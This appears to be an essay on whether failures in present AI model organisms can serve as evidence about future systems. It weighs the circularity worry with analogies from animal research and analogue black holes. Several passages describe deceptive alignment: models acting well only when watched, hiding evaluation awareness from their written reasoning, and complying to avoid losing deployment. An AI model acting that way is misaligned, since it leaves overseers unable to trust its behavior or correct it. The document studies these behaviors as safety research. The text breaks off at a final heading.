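# Matching the mechanisms of present AI failures to those of future systems whose internals are unknown

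## What does it mean for a present and a future failure to share a mechanism?

Mechanism matching is a standard of evidence in AI safety research. Researchers study failures in today's AI systems partly to learn about more capable future systems, whose failures could be catastrophic. The existing system is the *source system*, and the future system is the *target system*. Under this standard, a failure in the source counts as evidence about the target only if the same mechanism produces the failures in both. A *mechanism* here means the parts, processes and conditions that together produce a behavior.

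Resemblance may not be enough to show that two failures share a mechanism. Influenza and heatstroke, for example, can both raise a patient's temperature to 40 degrees. In influenza, the brain has raised the body's set temperature, which paracetamol lowers again. Paracetamol doesn't help with heatstroke, because there the body has failed to shed heat. A drug trial on influenza patients is therefore poor evidence about heatstroke.

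Doctors can say this because they know how both conditions work. That knowledge is much harder to get for AI systems, because nobody designs what goes on inside them.

### How a language model gets its behavior

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights or more. They start out random, so the first outputs are noise. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and measures the error. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would have reduced that error, and adjusts all the weights at once. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over trillions of words. This procedure is called gradient descent.

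Later stages of training use the same procedure with a different score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers or carries out tasks. A person, another model or an automatic test rates the results, and the adjustments make highly rated outputs more likely.

Engineers don't write down how the network should arrive at its answers. They choose the architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), the data and the score. Gradient descent then finds weights that score well, and very different inner procedures can score equally well. Anyone with access to the finished model can print out every weight, but the printout explains very little about which procedure the network uses.

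A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each pass produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the program adds it to the text before running the network again. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In the standard design, each pass starts only from the text so far, so writing a chain of thought lets the model work through problems that are too long for a single pass. Researchers can read the chain of thought, but the computation within a single pass leaves no such record.

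A *model organism* is an AI system that researchers have deliberately given a failure in order to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Most of the source systems that matter here are model organisms. This makes the question of mechanism pressing, because a researcher who has put a failure into a model needs to justify any claim that it would arise without intervention.

### One behavior, two mechanisms

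Suppose engineers tag every input as either training or deployment (use by real customers). Two models behave identically. Both are polite after the training tag and insult the user after the deployment tag.

In one model, engineers trained the behavior in directly. They wrote thousands of sample conversations, polite after one tag and insulting after the other, and trained the model to imitate them. The tag determines which behavior the model produces, so the model doesn't need to understand what training or deployment is.

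The other model never saw an insulting example. It has the aim of telling users that it hates them and information about what the tags mean. It reasons in its chain of thought that a grader will penalize insults during training but will be absent afterwards, so it stays polite until the tag changes. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) proposes an experiment of this kind, in which a prompt gives the model the hostile aim, training rewards helpful and harmless answers, and the researchers then switch the tag to see whether the aim has survived. A model that gets through training this way is a crude case of *deceptive alignment*, which means behaving as trainers want during training in order to pursue a different goal later.

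Researchers can tell the two models apart by changing the situation, but not by counting insults. One test is to replace the tags with a subtler clue that the model is deployed. Hubinger and colleagues suggested real people's health records, which privacy rules would probably keep out of training data. The model that learned the tag would have nothing to respond to, while the model that reasons about being watched may infer that it is deployed and turn hostile. Another test is to keep the deployment tag but add a note that graders will review these conversations too. The reasoning model then has a reason to stay polite, while the other will most likely keep insulting people because it learned to respond only to the tag.

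Mechanism matching pairs each model organism with the future failures it can provide evidence about, so which of these two is better evidence depends on the failure one is worried about. If the worry is that a saboteur will plant a secret trigger in a future system's training data, the model with the switch is a good source system and the reasoning model is irrelevant. If the worry is deceptive alignment, the reverse is true.

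Even the reasoning model supports a conclusion only within limits. Its mechanism required an aim at odds with its training, a cue that separated training from deployment, and enough ability to connect the two. These are the mechanism's *scope conditions*, the circumstances of training, data, abilities and oversight under which the researcher says it arises. The claim would not cover a target system that met none of them.

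The contrast also appears in experiments with real models. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the language model Kimi K2.6 as sales agents. Company policy was to push the paid plan, although the free plan always suited the customer, and a file in the working environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Training had given one version the aim of helping as many people as possible over time and a habit of treating rules as means to an end. The control version had received only the parts of that training that covered using tools and the consequences of oversight.

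Both versions followed the policy more often under monitoring. The control followed it in 47.3% of monitored sessions and 12.1% of unmonitored ones, a gap of 35 points. The version with the implanted aim followed it in 9.9% and 0%, respectively, a gap of 10 points. Judged by behavior alone, the control is the more worrying model. But the researchers also had a language model sort the reasoning behind the compliant sessions by motive. It classed 75% of the control's compliant sessions as plain policy-following and 71% of the other version's as what the researchers call benign scheming, in which the model complied because a breach might end its deployment and leave future users without help.

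Those labels rest on few transcripts, because the version with the implanted aim complied in only a tenth of monitored sessions. The researchers had also chosen the wording of the tasks partly to bring out the scheming motive. Better evidence came from training both versions further, in monitored sessions only, with a reward for good work and policy compliance. Across three work environments, the gap in the version with the implanted aim grew from between 1 and 18 points to between 43 and 95. After the same training, the control showed no dependence on monitoring in two of the environments and some in the third, where it came from policy-following. So the difference in mechanism, which a count of sales pitches would have missed or even reversed, accompanied a large difference in the effect of further training.

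### The demand for a shared cause

In December 2023 the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis published *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend; AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Ruthenis argued that humans are the only known examples of the kind of mind people should worry about, and that humans scheme, deceive and fight over small differences in values. Alex Turner, who helped originate a theory of learned values called shard theory, objected in the comments that one could just as easily generalize from the fact that most humans care about other people and do not try to destroy the world. The analogy with humans can't settle the question if it supports opposite conclusions depending on which trait one picks. Turner wrote that a sound analogy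 needs "shared causal mechanisms which produce the outcome of interest".

Turner's example was a spring and an analog computer, a machine that represents quantities as voltages. A mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with friction *c*, moves according to the equation

*m*·*x*″ + *c*·*x*′ + *k*·*x* = 0,

where *x* is the distance from rest, *x*′ the speed and *x*″ the acceleration. An engineer can wire up amplifiers so that a voltage *v* obeys the same equation with *v* in place of *x*. The voltage then swings and dies away as the mass does, and the engineer can find out how long the real spring will bounce by watching a needle. There is nothing springy in the circuit. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy in just these terms, as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike.

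Turner said that similar equations *roughly* govern the two systems, and the match holds only within a certain range. If the spring is stretched too far, its pull stops being proportional to the distance, and if the voltage is too high, the amplifiers reach their limit. Past either point, we can't use the needle to predict the spring's behavior. The example also shows that "the same mechanism" has to mean sameness at some level of description, since a circuit and a spring don't share parts. How abstract that description can be is a difficult question for AI.

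It is also not enough for source and target to have some causes in common. Quintin Pope made this point about whether human evolution is evidence about AI, in a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope granted that evolution and AI development share causal factors; for example, both obey the laws of physics. But he argued that these factors play different roles in the two processes, so what we learn about them from evolution has only trivial or obvious implications for AI. By the same reasoning, the fact that two systems are both neural networks is not enough to show that their failures share a mechanism.

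Physicists once studied the lines in the light that atoms give off by analogy with sound, as if the lines were something like the overtones of a vibrating body. Quantum theory then showed that the lines have an entirely different explanation. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts this case and adds that the failed analogy was still useful, because discoveries stood out against the expectations it had created. An analogy without a shared mechanism can suggest where to look, but it isn't evidence for what one will find.

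Turner also had a practical reason for insisting on mechanism, which is that different mechanisms require different safeguards. Software that reads the chain of thought might stop an ordinary model that people have prompted and equipped to act as a harmful agent, but it would be nearly useless against a model that plots within its forward passes and never writes the plan down.

### Looking inside the source system

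The other statement of the demand, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, concerns the present system. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that researchers might well produce a model that behaves one way in training and another in deployment, but that without transparency tools (methods for reading a network's internals) it would still be hard to know whether the failure had arisen for the reasons that cause worry about the future. Their stopgap was a hidden scratchpad where the model writes its reasoning. The researchers remove this reasoning before the grader sees the answer, so that training puts no direct pressure on it to look innocent.

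A scratchpad helps only if the model writes down what matters. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, but never to mention evaluation in its chain of thought. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers when the prompt reminded the model of the identity it had learned in training. The chain of thought mentioned that the question looked like a test in only 17% of the cases the researchers checked. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the network's internal numbers could reliably identify the answers that would carry the sign.

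This model's makers had trained it to stay silent, so the case shows only that written reasoning *can* leave out something the answer depends on. Figures that Donnelly and colleagues cite from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that something similar happens without such training. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought the subject up unasked 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

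Some information can already be read from the internals of present models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in each of six models, a simple classifier could use the network's internal numbers to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. It scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But matching mechanisms requires knowing whether recognizing a test changed what the model did. That is harder to find out than whether the model recognized a particular prompt as a test, which is itself harder than sorting the two kinds of prompt.

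### The side that does not exist

All these difficulties arise with systems that researchers have on their own computers, where they can alter the prompt, repeat the training and compare the result with a control. The source side of the comparison is hard, but researchers can study it. Turner's engineer is in an even better position, able to measure both the spring and the circuit.

When a claim concerns a future catastrophe, researchers don't yet have the future system to examine. Turner asked Ruthenis how anyone knows that a future AI will have internal goals that link up across situations, so that it pursues them reliably over time. Ruthenis answered that nobody could say which view of such minds was right until researchers had either studied an AGI or found a formal theory of how one thinks. Ruthenis added that both camps were meanwhile generalizing from cases that might not apply. Some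 researchers hope that a theory such as mesa-optimization, which describes trained models that search for ways to achieve objectives of their own, can substitute for the missing observations. Philosophers of science call the underlying difficulty the *extrapolator's circle*, in which showing that a source resembles its target seems to require the knowledge of the target that the source was supposed to provide.

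## Is the requirement circular?

Mechanism matching can look like a standard that nobody could ever meet. The worry takes five steps:

1. A present failure is evidence about a future failure only if the same mechanism produces both.
2. To know that the same mechanism produces both, researchers must know the mechanism in the future system.
3. Nobody knows the mechanism in the future system.
4. So nobody knows of any present failure that it is evidence about a future one.
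5. If somebody did know the future mechanism, they could predict the failure from it directly and would not need the present one.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4. If step 5 is added, research on present failures looks pointless, because nobody can use the results until the future mechanism is known, and by then nobody needs them.

Step 4 is about what people know, though. A model organism built this year might share its mechanism with a system built in ten years, and somebody able to look inside both would learn a lot from comparing them. If the argument's premises hold, it shows that nobody can yet tell which present failures are relevant, not that none are. That is still a problem for anyone who has to decide which experiments to trust.

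### The same argument about animal experiments

Biomedical researchers faced this argument first, because they routinely experiment on one species to learn about another. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used it against animal research in the 1990s. In *Causal Disanalogy I*, they say that laboratory animals serve mainly as causal analogue models, meaning that an experiment uncovers the mechanism of a disease in the animal and doctors extend the result to people by analogy. They set three conditions for this inference. The animal and the human must share causal properties, those properties must be causally connected with the effect in question, and the two species must not differ in any other way that matters to that effect.

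The third condition produces the circle. Different species often do the same job by different means. To excrete phenol, for example, an animal's body first attaches either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it so that it dissolves in water. Pigs use glucuronic acid for about 95% of their phenol and humans for about 12%. Only tests on humans can rule out a difference like that, and the point of using animals was to avoid those tests.

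LaFollette and Shanks also gave animals a second role as hypothetical analogue models, which suggest ideas without confirming them. Someone who had studied only pigs would have guessed, wrongly, that humans rely on glucuronic acid to process phenol. Someone who had studied rats, which process 45% of their phenol with sulphate, would have come closer, since humans process 80% that way. Both guesses were reasonable, and researchers needed human data to tell which was better. By the same reasoning, researchers could use any model organism in AI safety to generate hypotheses about future systems, but not to test them.

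One way to resist this conclusion is to reject step 1 and do without mechanisms altogether. Reiss (2017) points out in *Against External Validity* that every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species, a regularity that the International Agency for Research on Cancer relies on. So if a new substance causes cancer in people, we should expect a positive result in some animal. Such a result gives some support to the claim that the substance causes cancer in people, whether or not the mechanisms match.

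So step 1 is too strong as a general rule about evidence. But the support can be very weak. LaFollette and Shanks cited a test in which 19 of 20 substances that probably don't cause cancer in humans caused it in rats. If nearly everything gives rats cancer, we learn little when another substance does. Reiss, too, holds that support of this kind doesn't justify belief until researchers have ruled out rival explanations. Researchers also found the regularity by using a list of known human carcinogens. AI safety has no list of catastrophes in advanced systems to check against the behavior of earlier, weaker models, so step 1 still holds there because there is no alternative.

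### Comparing part of the mechanism

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), and asked how anyone could know that source and target are alike in the relevant causes "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target". Reviewing Steel's book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott asks what justifies an inference from the model if nobody has confirmed it in the target, and what use the model is if somebody has.

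Steel's answer is that there is a middle ground between knowing nothing about the target's mechanism and knowing all of it. The method, *comparative process tracing*, begins with the source, where researchers follow the chain of causes from beginning to end. They then compare source and target only at the links where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, writes such a chain as

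C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y,

where C is exposure to a poison, Y is cancer, and the letters between are the stages that connect them. Suppose that every influence of C on Y has to pass through E, which makes E a bottleneck. If a change in C also changes E in the target, then nothing along the way has blocked it, and nobody needs to inspect X, A, Z or B. What remains is the step from E to Y.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from molds that can contaminate food. It causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. People who eat a lot of it have more liver cancer than others, but hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer, is common in the same populations. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxin to volunteers to find out whether people respond more like rats or more like mice.

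Liver enzymes first convert aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound. This happens in much the same way in rats, mice and humans, but faster in mice, so a researcher who compared only this stage would have expected mice to get more cancer. Mouse livers, however, are extremely good at the next stage, making the compound harmless by attaching the molecule glutathione to it, while rat and human livers are not. Any compound that remains reactive binds to DNA, forming adducts. Cells with adducts develop a characteristic mutation, in which an adenine-thymine pair replaces a guanine-cytosine pair. Researchers found this mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They also found it in active cancer-promoting genes in rats that had eaten aflatoxin, but not in the same genes in unexposed rats. Steel concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

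In *Determination of Aflatoxin B1 Biotransformation and Binding to Hepatic Macromolecules*, Heinonen, Fisher and colleagues (1996) gained this partial access to the target by taking thin slices of liver from three people who had died, keeping the tissue alive in culture, and exposing it to radioactively labeled aflatoxin for two hours. The laboratory had already done this with rats and mice. Mouse slices attached glutathione 70 times as fast as rat slices and ended up with less than 2% as many DNA adducts. The human slices produced no detectable glutathione product.

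The human tissue collected fewer adducts than the rat tissue, although with so little protection it should have collected more. The three human livers had 3%, 13% and 26% of the rat level, and the lowest was barely above the mouse level. Heinonen and colleagues inferred that people either make less of the reactive compound or have a defense that nobody had yet described. This undercuts the suggestion in Trott's review that, because rats form fewer adducts, the effect in rats is probably a lower bound for the effect in humans. The comparison does support the more modest claim that aflatoxin damages human DNA by the same route through which it gives rats cancer.

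Steel's own theorem is no stronger than this. Russo (2009) explains it in *Comparative process tracing*. The theorem applies if a factor raises the chance of an outcome in the source and no route from the factor to the outcome pushes in the opposite direction. The factor then also raises the chance of the outcome in the target, provided that at least some members of the target population have the mechanism in unblocked form. This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Russo adds that it doesn't identify the target's mechanism either, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. This second gap matters for AI because Turner wanted to know the mechanism, which determines which safeguards will work. Knowing only that future systems will be more likely to fail wouldn't help with that.

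### Were the rats redundant?

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, think that Steel's argument is still circular. Steel relied on research that included humans to show that the early chemistry is alike in rats and people, and on human samples to show that the detoxification stage is alike. Once researchers have the human result for a link, they no longer need the rat result, so step 5 of the circularity argument applies to every link they compare.

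But nobody observed a tumor growing in a slice of human liver. The rat studies linked damaged DNA to cancer, and the human tissue gave a reason to think that people belong in the same group as the rats. Neither would have been enough alone. Howick and colleagues also object that the human research used blood samples in the laboratory and didn't measure clinical outcomes. That is a fair criticism, but it is also why the rats were still needed. Khosrowi's more careful condition for avoiding circularity is that what we know about the target must not be enough, by itself, to identify the effect, and the evidence from human liver slices meets that condition.

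Their worry about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because it is unclear how anyone could know that every influence passes through the chosen link. Doctors once reasoned that extra heartbeats after a heart attack lead to sudden death, so drugs that suppress the extra beats should save lives. In a trial of this idea, researchers stopped giving two of the drugs after ten months, when 4.5% of the patients on them had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo. The drugs had set off another process, which nobody suspected, that bypassed the supposed bottleneck.

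Even a correct match can mislead, because the second system may also have a mechanism that the first lacks. Parkkinen and Williamson, in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, describe the 2006 trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in humans as in the monkeys on which researchers had tested the drug. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused no harm in the monkeys, and had a catastrophic immune reaction. The likely explanation is that one type of human immune cell carries the receptor while its counterpart in monkeys does not.

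Parkkinen and Williamson nevertheless think that Howick and colleagues are too pessimistic. Hidden mechanisms are most dangerous for predictions about a whole organism, and much less so for narrow predictions, such as whether a compound binds to a particular molecule. They also point out that researchers can have reason to think a mechanism is shared without inspecting the target. Species with a common ancestor are likely to have inherited the same parts, and a result that turns up in many dissimilar species probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

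Step 2, then, is false as it stands, and language models provide a small example. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked one simple component, an attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token, during the training of Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random sets of starting weights for each size. The component emerged at around the thousandth training step, almost regardless of size or starting weights. Anyone who trained another Pythia model from new starting weights could expect it to contain the component, and could predict roughly when the component would appear, before looking inside the model.

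This prediction is about as easy as such predictions get, because the models share a design and their training data, and attending to the previous token is useful to almost anything that predicts text. The component's location varied a good deal between models, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the rest of the network does with the information. It is much less obvious that every network would develop a disposition to deceive its trainers. Still, the example shows that we can sometimes have good reason to expect a mechanism in a system whose internals nobody has examined.

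### When the target does not exist

In the biomedical cases, the people researchers wanted to learn about already existed. Researchers could study slices of their livers and consult years of their medical records. Khosrowi distinguishes *attributive* from *predictive* extrapolation. In attributive extrapolation, the supposed cause and its effect have both already occurred in the target, and the question is whether one produced the other. In predictive extrapolation, neither has occurred yet. The aflatoxin case was attributive because people had already eaten the toxin and liver cancer had already occurred.

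Khosrowi's example of the predictive kind is a program that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. Suppose that it has reduced malaria in one region because people hung the nets over their beds. In a second region nobody has ever received a net, so no survey of net use there can show whether people would hang the nets up or use them for something else, such as fishing. Researchers can still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes or ask residents what they would do with a net.

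Steel's method, comparative process tracing, compares the source and target at the stages of a mechanism where they are most likely to differ. For deceptive alignment, that is the first stage, in which training leaves a model with an aim its trainers don't want. Researchers deliberately put that aim into a model organism, whereas ordinary training would have to produce it in a future system. Each new generation of models may give a partial view of later ones, but researchers cannot yet examine any stage of the mechanism in the target, so they cannot make the most informative comparison.

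Researchers also cannot simply generalize from existing models, as a biologist might from a wide range of species. Trott notes that these models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since companies and laboratories build what serves their own commercial or scientific purposes.

The target may also change because of what researchers learn. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Everyone benefited at first. Then landowners, who now had to clear each harvest quickly to plant the next, rented combine harvesters instead of hiring their poorer neighbors. An accurate account of the village before the project would no longer have been accurate afterward. Similarly, AI developers read about failures in present models and train against them, so the experiments partly shape the systems they build next.

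People can sometimes make the target resemble the source. When the US Federal Communications Commission planned to auction broadcasting licenses in the early 1990s, experimenters tested different rules in the laboratory, and the Commission ran the real auctions under the rules that had worked best. Reiss cautions that this works only as far as an institution can copy the experiment, and that some differences will remain and may matter. AI developers could try the reverse and keep a new system outside the scope conditions of a failure they have seen in an old one. So step 3 is true today, but people will partly decide the mechanism in a future system.

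### Three diagnoses

The charge of circularity could mean that the requirement is viciously circular, that it makes evidence depend on a hypothesis, or that it yields only conditional conclusions. Not all of these complaints succeed.

An argument is viciously circular if it needs its own conclusion as a premise. Suppose a researcher implants a hidden aim in a model, watches it behave well in training and badly afterwards, and concludes that future systems will do the same. A colleague asks why future systems would have such an aim, and the researcher points to the model. This argument is viciously circular because the researcher has no other reason to expect the aim. If a separate theory of training gave such a reason, the experiment would not have to supply it, and the argument would not be circular. Mechanism matching requires that present and future systems share a mechanism, but the evidence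 that they share it doesn't have to come from the present system.

On the second, milder diagnosis, an experiment on a present model bears on a future system only if we assume something about how the future system will work. Reiss recommends making this assumption explicit by starting with a hypothesis about the target and asking what we should expect to observe if it were true. Most evidence depends on some assumption. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only because we assume that mercury expands with heat. Physicists have tested that assumption thoroughly, but the assumptions about future AI are mostly untested. Turner and Ruthenis could accept every result about present models and still disagree about what the results imply for future systems, because they start from different views of what those systems will be like. We can use probability theory to work out how much an experiment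 should count when the assumption behind it is only probable.

Generalizing from reassuring results requires an assumption too. When researchers gave compactin, the first statin, to rats, it had almost no effect on their cholesterol, and the company Sankyo effectively dropped it. The biochemist Akira Endo kept working on it and found that the rat liver compensates by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. Compactin lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now a standard treatment for people. The failure in rats would have been evidence about humans only if human livers compensated in the same way. Similarly, a present model that passes every safety test is reassuring about later systems only if whatever keeps it well behaved will also be at work in them.

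According to the third diagnosis, experiments of this kind support only the conditional claim that if a future system has mechanism M in circumstances S, it will fail in way F. Such a claim can be very useful. When Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave their sales agent with the implanted aim further training under monitoring, its behavior came to depend much more on whether it was monitored. The extra training could instead have made it compliant everywhere. The result supports the claim that if a system has such an aim, rewarding it for compliance under monitoring can teach it to comply only under monitoring. The experiment provides no evidence about whether any future system will have such an aim.

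But the conditional is itself an extrapolation. The monkeys and the volunteers in the TGN1412 trial both had the mechanism, yet the drug was harmless to the monkeys and catastrophic for the volunteers. So the claim must also assume that nothing else in the future system blocks M or adds to its effects. The more a future system can do that present models can't, the harder it is to be confident in that assumption.

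The third diagnosis is accurate for most model organisms. The experiment supports a conditional claim, and a researcher with independent grounds for expecting M can draw an unconditional conclusion that is only as strong as those grounds. The conditional claim is enough for some purposes. For example, a developer who learns that M arises under a certain kind of training can avoid that training without knowing how likely M was. But judging how dangerous future systems will be requires knowing how likely M is, and an experiment in which researchers put M into the model themselves can't establish that.

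## Can an experiment today support a claim about a system nobody can examine?

Suppose researchers find a dangerous mechanism that ordinary training produced in a model. They can't examine a future system to check whether it has the same mechanism. Should the finding change their estimate of how future systems will behave? Philosophers of physics have debated a very similar question since 2014. Physicists expect black holes to emit a glow too faint to detect, so several laboratories have looked for the same effect in water tanks and ultracold gases.

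### A glow too faint to detect

Nothing that crosses the boundary of a black hole, its event horizon, can get out, not even light. But in the mid-1970s, Stephen Hawking combined quantum theory with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and calculated that black holes should radiate as warm objects do. The temperature of this *Hawking radiation* is proportional to the gravity at the horizon, which is weaker for heavier black holes.

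The black holes that astronomers can detect are so heavy that their Hawking radiation should be millions of times colder than the cosmic microwave background, which is left over from the early universe. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, explain that fluctuations in this background hide the signal. Much smaller black holes would be hotter, and a space telescope has searched for traces of them, but astronomers have yet to find one.

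Nobody can observe the radiation, and the calculation that predicts it has a gap, known as the trans-Planckian problem. As radiation climbs away from the horizon, gravity stretches its wavelength so much that radiation with an ordinary wavelength far from the black hole must have started with one shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ meters. The calculation therefore relies on theories at a scale where physicists expect them to fail, and physicists have no established theory to replace them.

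### A black hole for sound

In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed building a substitute for a black hole. If water rushes down a bathtub drain faster than sound can travel up through it, sound from a loudspeaker below the drain can't get out. The place where the two speeds are equal is a horizon for sound. Unruh called such a system a dumb hole, using "dumb" to mean "mute".

The resemblance is mathematical as well as visual. Sound waves in a suitable moving fluid obey the same form of equation as certain waves near a black hole. The position of the horizon depends on one term in each equation:

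fluid: *c*ₛ² − *v*²

black hole: *c*² − 2*Gm*/*r*

Here *c*ₛ is the speed of sound, *v* the speed of the flow, *c* the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant, *m* the mass of the black hole and *r* the distance from its center. The horizon is where the term reaches zero. The flow speed *v* has the same role as √(2*Gm*/*r*), the speed Newton's physics gives for an object that has fallen to *r* from very far away. Unruh could therefore repeat Hawking's derivation for the fluid. He predicted that a dumb hole emits faint thermal sound, at a temperature proportional to how steeply the flow speed changes at the horizon.

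This match holds only under certain conditions, which physicists can list exactly. Field (2021), in *The latest frontier in analogue gravity*, derives the equation step by step and notes each assumption. For example, the fluid must have no viscosity and must not swirl, its density must depend only on pressure, and the sound waves must be small. Field adds that real experiments rarely, if ever, satisfy all the assumptions.

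The fluid has its own version of the trans-Planckian problem. If we trace the sound back to the horizon, its wavelength becomes shorter than the distance between the fluid's molecules. The equations treat the fluid as continuous, so they fail at that scale. But physicists know the fluid's small-scale structure, and they can run the experiment. If the sound appears anyway, the equations' prediction held for that fluid despite their failure at small scales.

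The first experiments came in 2008. In 2011 Silke Weinfurtner and colleagues measured waves in a water tank and found that their spectrum agreed with Hawking's prediction. The researchers had to send waves in to trigger the effect, whereas a black hole would radiate spontaneously. Jeff Steinhauer reported a spontaneous version in 2016 in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum object. He inferred the radiation from quantum correlations between sound on the two sides of the horizon.

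Physicists disagreed about what this meant. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) contrasts Steinhauer, who spoke of experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, with Daniel Harlow, who said such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

### The universality argument

To confirm a claim about the black hole with an experiment on the fluid, researchers need both a shared equation and a reason to think that the differences between the two systems don't matter. The equation alone is not enough, because it could be right for the fluid and wrong for the black hole.

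Physicists call a behavior universal if it appears in systems made of different things. Some metals and fluids, for instance, follow the same mathematical laws near a change of phase, although their atoms interact in different ways. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold argued that Hawking radiation is universal too. They didn't know how very short waves behave near a black hole, so they considered a wide range of possibilities in which short waves travel at different speeds from long ones. They found that the radiation was almost the same across this range, provided certain conditions held. One condition was that the shortest waves start in their lowest-energy state, as judged by someone falling freely into the black hole.

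In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014) combined this theoretical argument with the experiments. If the effect doesn't depend on microscopic detail, it doesn't matter that the fluid consists of atoms and the black hole doesn't. Finding the effect in several media with different microscopic structures is evidence that it doesn't depend on that detail. They concluded that detecting it in diverse laboratory systems could confirm that real black holes radiate.

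The results could have contradicted the experimental half of this argument, which counts in its favor. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) defends the same strategy and accepts that future experiments in other media may fail to find the effect.

### Does the argument beg the question?

Crowther and colleagues object that the argument is circular. One of its steps is that Hawking's model describes black holes adequately, and anybody who accepts that step already has to accept that black holes radiate, because the model entails it. They distinguish the claim that anything the model describes will radiate, whatever it consists of, from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Experiments on fluids can support the first claim, but they support the second only for somebody who already believes that the model fits black holes. This is another case of the extrapolator's circle, in which nobody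 can sample the target.

They also think universality doesn't close the gap, because the 2005 argument has its own conditions. It assumes a preferred frame of reference at very small scales, which would break a symmetry of relativity that has held up well in experiments. Unruh and Schützhold themselves wrote that violations of their conditions don't appear to be unphysical.

Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that the argument is circular only in a harmless sense. It relies on a general rule, that systems of different types behave alike in some respect, while trying to show that the rule is reliable, but it doesn't use its conclusion as a premise. They think this circularity is acceptable if independent reasoning of another kind supports the rule. They also deny that inaccessibility is a barrier in itself, since physicists regard the nuclear reactions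 in the core of a star as established even though nobody can manipulate the core.

The example of stars shows that we can know about things we can't reach, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The nuclei in a star are the same kinds found on Earth, whereas a fluid and a black hole are different kinds of thing, and the dispute is about whether they behave alike despite that.

*What's so special about black hole simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2025) gives a better reply. In 1610 Galileo argued that the Moon has mountains because the patterns on its surface resembled the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. His argument assumed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had tested. If an untested assumption about the target made evidence worthless, Galileo would have had no evidence for lunar mountains, which is hard to believe.

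Nappo and Cangiotti don't accept the universality argument either. They argue that without a known connection between fluids and black holes, each new fluid only lengthens a list of instances, which is weak evidence when we know that the next case differs from all the earlier ones. Biologists who generalize from one species to another can point to common ancestry, but fluids and black holes have no common ancestry. Nappo and Cangiotti prefer to rely on similarities that physicists can recognize without accepting Hawking's model. In both systems a stable horizon traps waves, the waves have a maximum speed, and very short wavelengths threaten Hawking's prediction. If those wavelengths turn out to be harmless in the fluid, we have a little more reason to expect the same of black holes. They think that significant confirmation would take something like direct observation.

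How strongly a laboratory fluid experiment supports a claim about black holes depends on the differences between the two systems. *Dumb Hole Disanalogies* (Curiel, 2021) lists eleven. Curiel considers the most serious to be that a black hole involves both spacetime and a quantum field, and only the field gets excited, whereas in the laboratory a single fluid plays both roles. Curiel wants physicists to check that none of the differences undermines the inference, but doesn't conclude that the analogy is useless.

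Field (2021) argues in *Putting theory in its place* that we can learn about a particular domain from a universality argument only if we know enough about the domain's microscopic structure or can test its large-scale behavior. Physicists cannot yet do either well enough for black holes. Even so, according to Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Field rejects only significant confirmation and allows that the experiments might give incremental support.

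### Putting numbers on the inference

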